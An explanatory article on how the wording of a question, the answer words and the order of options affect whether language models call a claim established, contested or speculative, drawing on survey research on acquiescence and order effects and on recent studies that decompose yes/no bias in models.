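# How question wording changes whether a language model calls a claim established or speculative

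## Evidential labels and the ways a question can be worded

People often ask language models how well research supports a claim, such as whether it is established, disputed by experts or little more than a guess. The model often answers with a single word, which can depend on how the question is worded as well as on the claim. Survey researchers have studied similar effects in people since at least the 1940s. Research on language models is newer, and most of the experiments use true-or-false, moral or legal questions. Few ask a model how strong the evidence for a claim is.

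### What the labels describe

A claim's evidential status is how well the available evidence supports it. An evidential label is the word a model uses for that status: established, contested or speculative.

Organisations that assess research for governments have had to define words like these. IPBES, the intergovernmental platform that assesses research on biodiversity, defines four terms. A finding is "well established" if there is a comprehensive synthesis of the research or if several independent studies agree. It is "established but incomplete" if there is general agreement but the studies are few or address the question only imprecisely. It is "unresolved" if several independent studies reach different conclusions, and "inconclusive" if there is little evidence and major gaps remain. "Well established", "unresolved" and "inconclusive" roughly correspond to established, contested and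 speculative, but "established but incomplete" has no counterpart. A claim supported by three small studies that all agree could reasonably be called established or speculative, and the wording of a question can probably affect the label most for claims like this.

Contested and speculative claims are both uncertain, but for different reasons. The 2001 *Working Group II* report from the IPCC, the United Nations panel on climate change, observed that "uncertainty" can mean anything from near-certainty to speculation, and that it can come from missing information or from disagreement about what is known. A question is open when twenty studies conflict and also when no study exists, but a reader would want to respond differently in each case. The report also mentions differing standards of evidence, which can lead two careful people to read the same studies and disagree about whether a claim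 is established.

A claim's status as established or speculative is separate from its truth and its probability. The claim that microbes live on a particular distant planet is speculative today, though it is already either true or false. It is well established that a fair coin has an even chance of landing heads, but even odds on the distant microbes would only express ignorance. In its guide for authors, IPBES reserves the phrase "about as likely as not" for estimates that rest on evidence and tells authors not to use it to convey a lack of knowledge.

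If a model has assessed a claim, its assessment should stay the same when the question is reworded. We call an assessment that does this a judgment, and a model may or may not have one for a given claim.

### One claim, six questions

Take the claim "Training on human preference ratings makes language models more sycophantic." Developers commonly have people rate a model's answers, then train the model to produce more answers like the highly rated ones. A sycophantic model tells users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. A person could ask about the status of this claim in several natural ways, but the relevant studies are the same however the question is worded.

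| Form | Question |
|---|---|
| Established | Is it established that training on human preference ratings makes language models more sycophantic? |
| Speculative | Is it speculative that training on human preference ratings makes language models more sycophantic? |
| Leading | Now that researchers have settled the matter, would you call it established that training on human preference ratings makes language models more sycophantic? |
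| List | Training on human preference ratings makes language models more sycophantic. Is this claim established, contested or speculative? |
| Reversed list | Training on human preference ratings makes language models more sycophantic. Is this claim speculative, contested or established? |
| Paraphrase | Is it established that language models become more sycophantic when developers train them on people's ratings of their answers? |

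The six questions differ in framing, which is any choice in how someone puts a question that leaves the claim and the evidence unchanged.

A question's polarity is the side of a judgment it names. "Is it established?" and "is it speculative?" differ in polarity, as do "is the evidence sufficient?" and "is the evidence insufficient?". Two questions are complementary if the correct answer to exactly one of them is "yes". The questions about sufficient and insufficient evidence are complementary, and so are "is it established?" and "is it not established?". "Is it established?" and "is it speculative?" are not complementary, because the correct answer to both is "no" when a claim is contested.

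The leading form takes for granted that researchers have settled the matter instead of asking whether they have. A model that answers only "yes" or "no" leaves this presupposition unchallenged, even though the person cited no study to support it.

The two lists contain the same three options in opposite orders. Both include the word "contested," which does not appear in any of the yes/no forms.

The paraphrase tests semantic consistency, which means giving the same answer to inputs that mean the same thing. Someone has to decide that the two sentences are equivalent before counting a changed answer against the model, because "makes" states a cause, while a strict reader might take "become more sycophantic when" to state only a correlation.

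Several tendencies in a model could make its answers differ across these forms, and an ordinary yes/no question doesn't separate them. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, an analysis of how models answer moral dilemmas, Huang (2026) points out that a "yes" is at once a verdict, a particular word, and an option with a place in the printed order. Suppose a model replies "yes" to both "Is the claim established? Answer yes or no" and "Is the claim not established? Answer yes or no". The replies contradict each other, but they aren't enough to determine which tendency caused the contradiction.

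Three biases could lead a language model to answer "yes" to a question such as "Is the claim established, yes or no?" whatever the claim's status. Position bias is a pull toward an answer option because of its place in the printed list, and an experimenter could check for it by printing "no or yes" instead. Answer-word bias is a pull toward the word "yes" or "no" itself, whatever it means in the question. Acquiescence, also known as yes-bias, is a tendency to agree with whatever a question proposes. Acquiescence and a pull toward the word "yes" usually predict the same reply, but they predict different replies to a question such as "You don't think the claim is established, do you?", where "no" expresses agreement.

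Verdict attachment is harder to detect. It is a preference for the affirmative verdict that remains after the experimenter has balanced words, labels and order. Huang tests for it by having models answer with neutral labels such as A and B, and independently varying which letter stands for which verdict, which verdict comes first, and whether the question asks if a claim is "established" or "not established". A model with verdict attachment would still lean toward affirming whichever verdict the question asks about. Huang distinguishes this from sycophancy because the prompts express no user opinion for the model to agree with.

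### What survey research found in people

Researchers usually demonstrate acquiescence by giving opposite statements to comparable groups of people. Kalton and Schuman (1982), in *Effect of the Question on Survey Responses*, describe one such experiment by Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser. Some respondents read that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime and lawlessness in the United States, and others read that social conditions are more to blame than individuals. Without acquiescence, agreement with one statement should be as common as disagreement with the other. But 59.6% agreed that individuals are more to blame, and only 43.2% disagreed with the reverse. The psychologist Jon Krosnick estimates that the acquiescence effect is typically about 10%.

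Simple arithmetic can separate the belief from the pull toward agreement. Let *b* be the share of people who hold the belief and *a* the pull. The original statement yields *b* + *a*, and the reversed statement, after recoding, yields *b* − *a*. The average of the two is *b*, and half the difference is *a*. For the crime statements, *b* is 51.4% and *a* is 8.2 points. The calculation assumes that the pull is equally strong in both directions, and responses to these two versions alone are not enough to check that.

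The problem is worst where a belief is rare or the topic unfamiliar, because more of the people who agree then have no other basis for their answer. Surveys of belief in rumors and conspiracy theories are especially exposed, since they rely heavily on agree/disagree, yes/no and true/false items. Six surveys in the United States and China gave respondents 53 political questions in either an original or a negated wording. Estimated belief was higher for all but one question when agreeing meant endorsing the original statement. In the Chinese sample, the original wording raised estimated belief in the rumor that Barack Obama was born abroad by 43 points. The exception was a question on whether the American government planned the attacks of September 11, 2001, for which the original wording lowered estimated belief by 12.5 points. Paying respondents for correct answers did not eliminate the bias.

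The effect does not seem to arise because some negated questions were not exact opposites of the originals. If it did, the average gap should have been smaller for the 35 questions with an unambiguous negation, but it was 8.9 points for those and 7.3 for the rest.

Researchers measured the effects of option order in a similar way, by showing the same list in two orders. In the 1984 American General Social Survey, interviewers handed respondents a card listing 13 qualities a child might have and asked for the three most desirable. Two-thirds of the respondents had the standard card and one-third had the list in reverse. Krosnick and Alwin (1987), in *An Evaluation of a Cognitive Theory of Response-Order Effects in Survey Measurement*, found that 65.7% chose honesty when it was third on the list and 48.4% when it was eleventh. Good manners drew 26.4% at the top of the list and 10.1% at the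 bottom. Consideration for others rose from 24.9% to 39.5% when it moved from eleventh to third. Assignment to the two cards was not purely random, and people with the standard card had more education, though Krosnick and Alwin argue that this probably hid part of the effect. Honesty was the most popular choice on both cards, but good manners fell from fifth most popular on the standard card to eleventh on the reversed one.

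A primacy effect is a gain from being early in a list, and a recency effect is a gain from being late. Krosnick and Alwin expect primacy when people read the options, since readers give early items more thought and may settle for the first acceptable one. They expect recency when an interviewer reads the options aloud, because the last option is freshest in memory and is followed by the longest pause. Much of the evidence from telephone surveys fits this prediction. *Response Order Effects in Dichotomous Categorical Questions Presented Orally* (Holbrook, Krosnick and colleagues, 2007) examined 548 experiments with two-option questions in Gallup telephone surveys. Most of the effects favored the last option, and they occurred most often when the question was hard to understand. But many experiments have found no order effect, and Kalton and Schuman cite four simple spoken questions where the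 first option, if anything, gained about 2%. The human results are a poor guide to whether a language model would favor early or late options, since a model doesn't hear the options read aloud or get tired reading a long list.

A common remedy for acquiescence is to replace agree/disagree items with a choice between two stated positions. This does not always help, because an item that produces a bias toward agreement in one format can produce a bias toward the last option in the other.

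The choice of options matters as well as their order. Kalton and Schuman report that explicitly offering a middle position raised the share of neutral answers by 10 to 20 percent in one series of experiments and by 15 to 49 percent in another. A model that isn't pushed to think about the literature could treat "contested" as a neutral answer, even though calling a claim contested is itself a claim about the state of research.

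Some survey respondents seem to have had no opinion before they were asked. When Schuman and Presser asked about proposed laws that hardly anyone could have heard of, 30% of people gave a view, but 10% or fewer did when "no opinion" was offered as an answer. Zaller and Feldman (1992) built a general account around such observations in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*. They drop the assumption that most people already have an opinion for a survey to record, because trivial changes in a questionnaire shift people's answers and the same people give different answers at different times.

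### When the reader sees only the label

Suppose an analyst asks a language model to summarize forty papers and mark the status of each main claim. The instruction might be "flag any claim that is speculative" or "flag any claim that is established". Someone who later reads the summary without seeing the instruction finds "(speculative)" after the claim about preference ratings and sycophancy, and assumes the label describes the evidence. If the instruction's wording changed that label, it may have shifted others in the same direction, because the same instruction applied to all forty papers. Comparing claims within the summary would not reveal the shift. If another analyst used a different instruction, the differences between the two summaries could look like scientific disagreement.

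Human assessors have procedures to counter some of these effects. IPBES warns its authors that phrasing affects how people interpret a finding (a 10% chance of dying sounds worse than a 90% chance of surviving) and suggests reporting both figures. It also suggests that authors write down their own confidence level before a group discussion, because groups tend to converge on a view once someone has expressed it. For each confidence term, it requires a "traceable account" that describes the type, amount, quality and consistency of the evidence and how far experts agree. Readers can use that account to dispute the label. A model's one-word label gives them nothing to check unless the user also asked for reasons.

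When a model calls the sycophancy claim established under one wording and speculative under another, there are four possible explanations, and more than one may apply. The two wordings may ask different questions, so that both answers are correct. The labels offered as answers, or their order, may have affected which one the model chose. The model may have leaned toward the answer that the question suggested. Or it may have had no settled judgment about the evidence and built its answer from the wording.

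## When a different answer is the correct answer to a different question

Suppose one user asks a model whether it is established that training on human preference ratings makes language models more sycophantic, and the model answers "no". Another user asks whether the same claim is speculative, and the model again answers "no". Both answers are correct if the claim is contested. In many other cases where a model seems inconsistent, the rewording could have changed the question, and the model could have answered both versions correctly.

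### Two "no" answers can both be correct

Two descriptions are contraries if they can't both be true of the same thing but can both be false of it. "Hot" and "cold" are contraries, since lukewarm water is neither. "Established" and "speculative" are contraries too. A contested claim is neither, and so is a refuted one, which the evidence counts decisively against. For example, the claim that the measles vaccine causes autism isn't established, and researchers have studied it too thoroughly for it to be speculative.

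For any claim P, there are four possible pairs of answers:

| "Is it established that P?" | "Is it speculative that P?" | What the two answers imply | Coherent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | P is established | Yes |
| No | Yes | P is speculative | Yes |
| No | No | P is contested or refuted | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | P has strong evidence and also hardly any | No |

The only incoherent pair of answers is yes to both "Is this claim established?" and "Is this claim speculative?" The best defense of a model that gives this pair is that the claim is borderline and the model applied a different standard to each question. But neither user specified a standard, so the wording probably caused any change, and the label would still depend on framing.

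Two answers can be coherent with each other and still be wrong, as when a model answers "no" to both questions about whether smoking causes lung cancer.

Other words for uncertainty leave a similar gap in the middle. An event with even odds is neither likely nor unlikely. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026), 19 language models assigned percentages to pairs of opposites such as "likely" and "unlikely". The averages for a pair did not add up to exactly 100, although they came closer than people's did.

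Suppose a model is asked two questions about each of 100 claims: "Is this established?" and "Is this speculative?" If 30 claims are established, 30 are speculative and 40 are neither, a perfect model answers yes/no for the first group, no/yes for the second and no/no for the third. A consistency test that requires opposite answers to the two questions would wrongly count this model as inconsistent on 40% of the claims. The model also answers "no" to 140 of the 200 questions, which could look like a bias toward "no".

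A worse model can even do better on the flip test. Suppose another model never treats a claim as contested or refuted, and calls each of those 40 claims either established or speculative. It gets all 40 wrong but shows no inconsistency on the test. A model that answered "yes" to both questions about each of the 40 claims would contradict itself every time, yet get the same 40% score as the perfect model.

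The score also depends on which claims the tester picked. If 10 claims were neither established nor speculative, instead of 40, the perfect model's apparent inconsistency would fall to 10%. If a flip test shows more inconsistency on nutrition than on chemistry, the reason may only be that nutrition has more contested claims.

Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2025), in *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, counted all four answer pairs for a similar set of contraries. They gave six models from 2024 and 2025 a factual question with a proposed answer and asked, in separate prompts, whether the model could verify the answer and whether it could refute it. A model that lacks the relevant knowledge should be able to do neither, which Allen and colleagues treat as a legitimate result. In one example, a model could neither verify nor refute that the discovery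 of America happened in 1492, because people disagree about who discovered it.

The larger models gave "neither" for about 11% of the answers and the smaller ones for about 20%. But larger and smaller models alike gave "both" for about 30%, meaning they claimed to verify and also to refute the same answer, which is contradictory on any reading of the questions. The rates varied a lot between developers. On one set of questions, OpenAI's models gave "both" 59% of the time and almost never gave "neither", while Anthropic's gave "both" 19.6% of the time and "neither" 30.4%. Allen and colleagues attribute the "both" answers to contradictions in what the models know, but a tendency to agree with any suggestion in the prompt would produce the same pattern. Their questions were also about whether a short answer is correct, not how well research supports a claim.

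### What "no" leaves open

The two status questions also differ in what a "yes" commits the speaker to. In ordinary English, someone who says P is established is also saying that P is true. If later research overturns P, people tend to say that P had only seemed established. Someone who says P is speculative takes no position on whether P is true.

A claim may be established, contested, speculative or refuted, and a "no" to "Is it established that P?" or "Is it speculative that P?" rules out only one of these. Someone who hears only "no" will probably assume the nearest opposite. If P is contested, "no" is correct for both questions, but a user who asked whether P is established may wrongly conclude that it is a guess, and a user who asked whether it is speculative may wrongly conclude that it is solid.

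The position of "not" also matters. E(P) means "it is established that P", and S(P) means "it is speculative that P". E(P) implies P, but S(P) implies neither P nor not-P. Not-E(P) means only that the evidence for P falls short. E(not-P) is much stronger, because it means the evidence shows P to be false. E(P) and E(not-P) can't both hold, but both fail whenever the matter is open. S(P) and S(not-P) usually hold together. For example, it is equally speculative that microbes live on a particular distant planet and that none do.

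A common way to test consistency on true-or-false questions is to negate the claim and check that the answer flips. This is reasonable for truth, since a claim and its negation can't both be true or both be false. If a tester used the same method on evidential status, a model would fail for correctly calling both a claim and its negation speculative.

### When "yes" changes its meaning

A model can also answer with a different word and mean the same thing. If someone asks "Do you not agree with what Finn did?", a person who disagrees can say "yes" (meaning "yes, I don't agree") or "no" (meaning "no, I don't"). Conventions differ between languages. In Japanese, *hai* ("yes") confirms the negative when it answers a neutral negative question. German and French have special words, *doch* and *si*, for contradicting a negative.

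Huang, Lu and Cai (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, measured how much this ambiguity affects language models. They collected 1.1 million replies from eight models in six languages, on up to 105 short stories about acts that range from acceptable to clearly wrong. They asked about the same act in several forms, including the plain "Was what Finn did wrong?" and the negative "Wasn't what Finn did wrong?". Some prompts let the model write any sentence, some required the sentence to start with "yes" or "no", and some had the model choose a letter that stood for a complete statement, such as "I oppose what Elsa did".

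They then classified the replies that started with "yes" or "no" in two ways. One was a fixed rule that used only the opening word and counted "yes" as affirming the term named in the question. The other used a judge model, Claude Sonnet 5, to interpret the whole sentence. The two methods disagreed on an average of 3.3% of replies to plain questions and 31.3% of replies to negative questions.

The full sentence seems to be the better guide to what the model meant. When three judge models at high reasoning effort reread a sample of the conflicting replies to negative questions, they agreed with the full-sentence reading 93% to 96% of the time. For the conflicting replies to plain questions, they agreed with it only about half the time. Some of the 3.3% is therefore the original judge's error, and the difference between plain and negative questions is probably larger than in the raw figures.

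The meaning of "yes" depended on the exact construction. In English, 97% of usable replies to questions like "Wasn't what Finn did wrong?" followed the pattern in which "yes" affirms the term in the question, compared with only 22% for questions like "Do you not agree with what Finn did?" If status questions behave the same way, a "yes" to "Isn't it established that P?" probably means that P is established, but a "yes" to "Do you not consider P established?" could easily mean the opposite. If a model answers "yes" to both "Is the claim established?" and "Is the claim not established?", the two answers may have the same meaning.

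Wording the negative question as "Is it false that" avoids most of this. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) pairs that wording with "Is it true that", because a question that starts with "Is it not correct that" can sound like a request to agree.

Huang and colleagues also checked whether changes in wording alter a model's judgments. They scored each story by how often the model's replies took one side of the moral question, averaged over two versions of the question, one naming a verdict, such as "wrong", and the other naming its opposite. A model's profile is its set of scores for all the stories in one language. They compared profiles by correlation, where 1 means two profiles rise and fall together perfectly.

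After negative questions, profiles from the opening words had a median correlation of only 0.67 with profiles from the full sentences of the same replies. The full-sentence profiles correlated at 0.94 with profiles from separate replies in which the model could write any sentence, so making the model start with "yes" or "no" hardly changed the judgments in its sentences. Similarly, when the question became negative, the correlation with published human ratings of how wrong each act is fell from 0.60 to 0.25 for the opening words but stayed at 0.63 for free sentences.

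The profiles were also partly recognizable across languages. All models condemn roughly the same acts, so before comparing profiles, Huang and colleagues subtracted the average profile for each language and each model's own average score. For 39 of the 48 combinations of model and language, the most similar remaining profile belonged to the same model in another language, against about 5 expected by chance. This is the best evidence here that a model's answers reflect something stable, because habits of answering vary with language. But the count was 39 only when models picked a lettered statement, and it fell to 15 when they answered in free sentences. Huang and colleagues suggest this is because free sentences are more often all-or-nothing, which leaves fewer differences to identify a model by, but they haven't shown that this is the reason. They also warn that similar profiles are not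 evidence of an internal state independent of language.

Their fixed rule also assumes that every act is either right or wrong, so it takes a "no" to "Was it wrong?" to mean that the act was right. But choosing to wear a blue shirt is neither. A model that correctly answers "no" to both questions about the shirt gets a score halfway between condemnation and approval, the same as an undecided model. Some of the lean toward "no" that Huang and colleagues found could also come from correct answers of this kind.

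### Answering a question that nobody asked

Sometimes the model's answer would be correct if the user had asked a different question. Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase*, studied prompts of the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The correct answer is always "yes", because the user has just said so. They tested 10 open-weight models on 1,000 statements, half of them true and half false, and replaced "believe" with 17 other expressions such as "suppose", "am certain" and "seriously doubt".

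Models were much more likely to confirm the belief when the statement was true. For "believe", average accuracy was 28 points higher on true statements than on false ones, and for "vaguely remember" it was 50 points higher. But for "seriously doubt", accuracy was about 14 points higher on false statements.

Nguyen and Salim argue that the models were checking whether a claim is true instead of whether the user believes it. In one case, a user supposed that Pope Urban III had called the First Crusade to recover the Holy Land from Buddhist rule. The model explained that it was Urban II and that the rulers were Muslim, then answered that the user did not suppose this. The reversal for "seriously doubt" fits this explanation, since a model checking facts will approve of doubting a false claim.

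Nguyen and Salim used a judge model to classify 9,000 written chains of reasoning, and 42.9% were mainly fact-checking. On false statements, the fact-checking chains led to the correct answer 25.1% of the time and the others 75.8% of the time. That comparison can't show that the fact-checking caused the errors, because something in the prompt could have caused both. So they also changed the instructions. For four expressions of positive belief, accuracy on false statements was 48.3% with no added instruction. It rose to 80.7% when they told the model that its job was not fact-checking, and fell to 37.2% when they required fact-checking. Moving "yes" to a different place in the list of options did not remove the gap.

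The problem was much smaller in some models than in others. With "believe" and the standard option order, Gemma 3 27B judged 97% of the false statements correctly, and Qwen 3.5 4B judged 28% correctly. Nguyen and Salim did not test closed models or conversations longer than one turn.

These replies are errors, even though the facts in them are often right. If a user asks what they believe and the model corrects the belief, it hasn't answered the question. The study explains why an answer can vary even when the model's knowledge stays the same, but that doesn't make the answer correct.

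A model could make the same substitution with evidential status. If it treated "Is it established that P?" and "Is it speculative that P?" as two ways to ask whether P is true, it would answer "yes" to both for claims it classifies as true and "no" to both for claims it classifies as false. It would then get every refuted claim right without assessing the evidence. The results for "seriously doubt" suggest that it might instead combine the fact-check with the tone of the word and call false claims speculative. Nguyen and Salim did not test words for evidential status, so their results don't settle which would happen.

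### Where the excuse runs out

Complementary questions still need opposite answers. If the wording makes clear what "yes" means, a model that answers both the same way has made a mistake.

Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, ran a test that meets these conditions. They used 160 short texts, each with three possible labels. For 60 of them, a model read a medical research question with passages from a study and had to say whether the answer, on that evidence, was yes, no or inconclusive, which is fairly close to judging evidential status. For the other 100, it had to say whether one sentence follows from another. Every prompt defined the labels and stated that exactly one applied. For each label, they asked "Is it true that the label is X?" and "Is it true that the label is not X?", which gave 480 pairs of questions.

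The tests used Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight language model, and Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text. They measured Qwen's answers in two ways, as the probability that its reply would begin with "yes" and as the probability it gave when the prompt asked for a number. A probability above one half counts as "yes".

| Model and measurement | "Yes" to both, of 480 pairs | "No" to both, of 480 pairs |
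|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, probability of the first word | 4 | 196 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, probability it wrote out | 47 | 10 |
| Jev | 31 | 1 |

Qwen's first-word probabilities gave contradictory answers on about 42% of the pairs. For one label in the sentence task, the average probability was 0.11 that the label applied and 0.42 that it did not, although the two should add up to 1. Difficulty with the word "not" can't fully explain the shortfall, because it was even larger when the question listed the other two labels instead of using "not".

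The two measurements of Qwen also erred in opposite directions, with one mostly giving "no" to both and the other mostly "yes" to both. At least some of the contradictions therefore come from how Li and colleagues extracted the answer. They also turned off the model's step-by-step reasoning, so these results may not apply to a model that reasons before answering.

Li and colleagues had no paraphrase control, so some of these contradictions might reflect a general sensitivity to wording. Imel and Qi (2026) included one in *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?*. They wrote 24 small scenarios with exactly two possible outcomes and described both in positive terms, such as "the token is red" and "the token is blue". They gave three small open models a scenario, a starting probability and the opinions of four peers, and asked for the probability of one outcome. They then asked about the other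 outcome and converted every number to match, so that a 75% chance of red became a 25% chance of blue.

The two reports should add up to 1. The size of the mismatch varied between models, but on average it was two to ten times the change in a model's report when Imel and Qi only paraphrased the sentence. Each scenario allowed only two outcomes, so the mismatch can't be justified by the possibility that neither description applied. Describing the other outcome with an explicit "not" increased the mismatch in two of the models and reduced it in the third.

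When a record in the prompt showed which outcome had occurred, two of the three models were exactly consistent on almost three quarters of the pairs. All three models have only three or four billion parameters, and a stronger model may be more consistent. Li and colleagues cite a comparison with human judges in which GPT-5's probabilities for a statement and its complement added up to almost exactly 1.

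## The case that answer words and option order move the label

One explanation for changing labels is that the model's judgment stays the same but the answer format distorts how the model reports it. The model has to answer "yes" or "no", or pick from a list of options, and it may favor a particular word or position in the list. If so, an experimenter who balances the words and positions should recover the same judgment under any wording.

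Asking the opposite question can reveal a contradiction in a model's answers, but it can't show whether the model was biased toward a verdict, a particular answer word or an option's position in the list.

Huang designed experiments to separate these tendencies, using 20 moral dilemmas and ten recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Most models ran under several reasoning settings, for a total of 23 configurations and 1.35 million replies. None of the questions concerned research evidence, so the examples below about sufficient evidence only illustrate the method.

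### Measuring the judgment without yes or no

Huang first estimated each model's view of each dilemma without asking a yes/no question. Every dilemma offers two courses of action, one that follows a moral rule and one that has better consequences. The models rated how acceptable each course was, for example from 0 to 10. Huang used 24 versions of the rating question, which varied the length and direction of the scale, which course the model rated, and whether the question asked if the course was acceptable, if it was right, or if one should take it. The model's stance, θ, is the average difference between its ratings of the two courses. It runs from −1, fully for the rule, to +1, fully for the course with better consequences.

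The ratings also changed with the wording, though not by much. Depending on the configuration, the typical spread of θ across versions was 0.10 to 0.21, while ratings across dilemmas spanned 1.35 to 1.98 units of the two-unit scale. Differences between dilemmas accounted for 79% to 97% of the variation. In the median configuration, about 90% of the spread across versions came from the wording and 10% from chance differences between repeated replies, so averaging many replies to the same question would barely have reduced the spread.

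Two dilemmas about veterinary care drew refusals from several models, and the main results use the other 18.

### What a flipped question can measure

Let p₊ be the share of replies that favor "sufficient" when "yes" means sufficient, and p₋ the share that favor "sufficient" when "no" means sufficient. Huang combines them in two ways:

z = p₊ + p₋ − 1

b = p₊ − p₋

The first number, *z*, estimates the model's stance, and the second, *b*, estimates its bias. The arithmetic is similar to that for the survey statements about crime, although *b* stood for the belief there.

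Suppose a model answers "yes" to "Is the evidence sufficient?" 55% of the time and "no" to "Is the evidence insufficient?" 85% of the time. Then z = 0.55 + 0.85 − 1 = 0.40, a moderate lean toward "sufficient". The bias is b = 0.55 − 0.85 = −0.30, which means the model answers "no" too often. Overall, it answers "yes" 35% of the time, the average of 55% and 15%. A consistent model would answer "yes" to half of the questions in such a pair, however it rated the evidence.

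To find out how much of the −0.30 comes from the printed order, the experimenter repeats both questions with "Answer no or yes". Suppose b is now −0.10. Reversing the order reverses the position effect but doesn't change the word effect, so position contributes half the difference between the two values, −0.10, and the word contributes their average, −0.20. A negative position effect means the model favors the option listed last.

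These two parts add up to the original b by definition, so the exact sum is not evidence that words and positions are the only causes. The −0.20 also doesn't separate a pull toward the word "no" from a preference for denying whatever the question proposes, because "no" is the denying answer in every version.

### Replacing the words with letters

Huang separates those two tendencies with neutral labels. For example, a prompt might ask whether the model approves of an action and tell it to reply with "A" for yes or "B" for no. Varying what the letters mean, the order of the options and the verb ("approve" or "oppose") gives eight versions. Each letter means "yes" in half the versions, and the affirmative answer comes first in half, so preferences for a letter or a position cancel in the average.

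Suppose that, on average across letters and orders, a model affirms that the evidence is sufficient 85% of the time and affirms that it is insufficient 45% of the time. Then p₊ is 0.85 and p₋ is 0.55, so its stance is again 0.40. But it affirms 65% of the questions overall and denies 35%, so its verdict attachment is the difference, 0.30.

The table shows some of the results. Negative values of b and of the word component mean a lean toward "no".

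| Configuration | Bias b | Word | Position | Verdict attachment, letters A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, reasoning off | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, reasoning off | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | +0.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, low effort | +0.12 | +0.12 | −0.01 | +0.32 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, no reasoning | +0.01 | +0.01 | 0.00 | +0.22 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, no reasoning | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.42 |
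| Gemini 3 Flash, high effort | −0.03 | −0.06 | +0.03 | −0.02 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest bias. Its b of −0.91 means that it answered "yes" to only about 5% of the questions when "yes" came first, whereas a consistent model would have done so half the time. With letters instead of words, its verdict attachment was close to zero, so the bias seems to have come almost entirely from the word "no" and its place at the end. The model still favored one of the two letters by about 0.40, but that preference cancels out when the letters swap meanings. The result is less certain than its size suggests, because many of Sonnet 4.5's replies did not fit the required format and the letter test covers only 11 of the 18 dilemmas.

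Models tended to favor one label over the other more strongly when the answer options were real words than when they were arbitrary marks. For Sonnet 4.5, this bias was 0.23 with the numerals 1 and 2, and 0.60 with "I do" and "I do not".

GPT-5.6 Luna shows the opposite problem. Its b was −0.08, with an interval that includes zero, so a tester who relied on flipped questions would have called it unbiased. With letters as the answers, it affirmed about 71% of the questions and denied 29%, a verdict attachment of +0.42. The attachment was nearly the same with numerals and with plus and minus signs.

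The models also leaned in different directions, so no single correction would fix all of them. Whether models generally favor "yes" or "no" is a separate dispute.

### Two objections to the decomposition

Someone who is neutral about an action could honestly answer "no" to both "Do you approve?" and "Do you oppose?", just as two "no" answers are correct for a contested claim. If Sonnet 4.5 was neutral about most of the dilemmas, its −0.91 would not be a bias.

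The letter test is good evidence against this. A neutral model should pick the letter for "no" both times, which would make its verdict attachment strongly negative, but Sonnet 4.5's was +0.04. Huang also compares Sonnet 4.5 with GPT-5.4 mini. By their own ratings, both models were close to undecided on nearly all the dilemmas, yet the word component was −0.70 for one and about zero for the other. So being undecided doesn't by itself make a model say "no" twice.

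The second objection is more serious because an opposite question can be written in more than one way, and the choice affects which bias appears. For three configurations, Huang replaced the approve/oppose pair with two full questions about opposite courses of action, so "yes" favored a different course in each. Luna's verdict attachment fell from between +0.38 and +0.42 to between +0.07 and +0.13, depending on the labels, and none of the new values was clearly different from zero. At the same time, a bias toward "no" appeared, and the word component went from −0.03 to −0.29. Sonnet 4.5 still said "no" to nearly everything, with a b of −0.96.

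Luna's verdict attachment is therefore partly a product of the approve/oppose wording. A general preference for affirming should also have shown up in the ordinary yes/no questions, unless an equally strong pull toward "no" cancelled it. But when the labels were the Chinese words for "yes" and "no", and the experiment varied which word meant which, Luna's pull toward either word was only 0.02 and its verdict attachment was still +0.36. The lean may arise when the model has to translate its answer into an assigned code. A person who asks about evidence in the ordinary way doesn't assign a code, so they might never encounter this bias.

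### What reasoning changes

Letting a model reason before answering removed much of the largest biases. With a reasoning budget of 8,000 tokens (words or parts of words), Sonnet 4.5's b went from −0.91 to −0.22, and its extra pull toward real words, compared with arbitrary labels, disappeared.

In other models, reasoning removed one bias but left another. With reasoning off, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a word component of −0.15 and a position component of −0.13. At maximum effort, the position component shrank to −0.02, but the word component stayed about the same, at −0.16. Telling this model to think harder would have made its answers depend less on whether "yes" or "no" came first, but they would have leaned toward "no" about as much as before.

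Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 mini had almost no bias (b) on flipped questions, but its b rose to +0.19 at low effort and was +0.11 at high effort. Luna improved with more reasoning, as its verdict attachment fell from +0.42 to +0.32 and then +0.22, but its b barely changed, staying between −0.07 and −0.09 at every level.

The models did not always reason when more reasoning was requested. At low effort, Sonnet 4.6 used no reasoning tokens on 96.5% of calls, and Sonnet 5 used none on 99.1%. With a budget of 8,000 tokens, Sonnet 4.6 used a median of seven. A comparison between "low effort" and "off" may therefore compare two nearly identical conditions.

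Another weakness of the Sonnet 4.6 comparison is that Huang collected the maximum-effort replies about two weeks after the others, and the model's behavior can change in that time even if its name doesn't. Over seven weeks between June and August 2026, a measure of its preference for one printed position fell by about half, from −0.18 to −0.09, while its lean toward "no" on the same questions stayed at −0.273. Some of the apparent effect of reasoning on position could therefore come from a change in how Anthropic was serving the model, although the drop at maximum effort was larger than the drop over those seven weeks.

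### Undecided items move most

The averages above conceal large differences between dilemmas. When a model had a clear view, it gave consistent answers to both questions. The answers came apart when its ratings put it near the middle. Huang describes this pattern with one equation:

p± = σ((θ ± m)/s)

Here θ is the stance from the ratings, and m is how far the wording shifts it. The plus sign applies when "yes" favors the positive side, and the minus sign applies when "no" does. The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability: 0 gives one half, large positive numbers give probabilities near 1, and large negative numbers give probabilities near 0. The parameter s measures how gradually the answers change with stance, so a model with a small s switches abruptly from one answer to the other as its stance crosses zero.

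Suppose that m and s are both 0.3, and that positive values of θ favor "sufficient".

| Stance θ | "Sufficient" when "yes" means it (p₊) | "Sufficient" when "no" means it (p₋) | Bias b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.46 |
| 0.3 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
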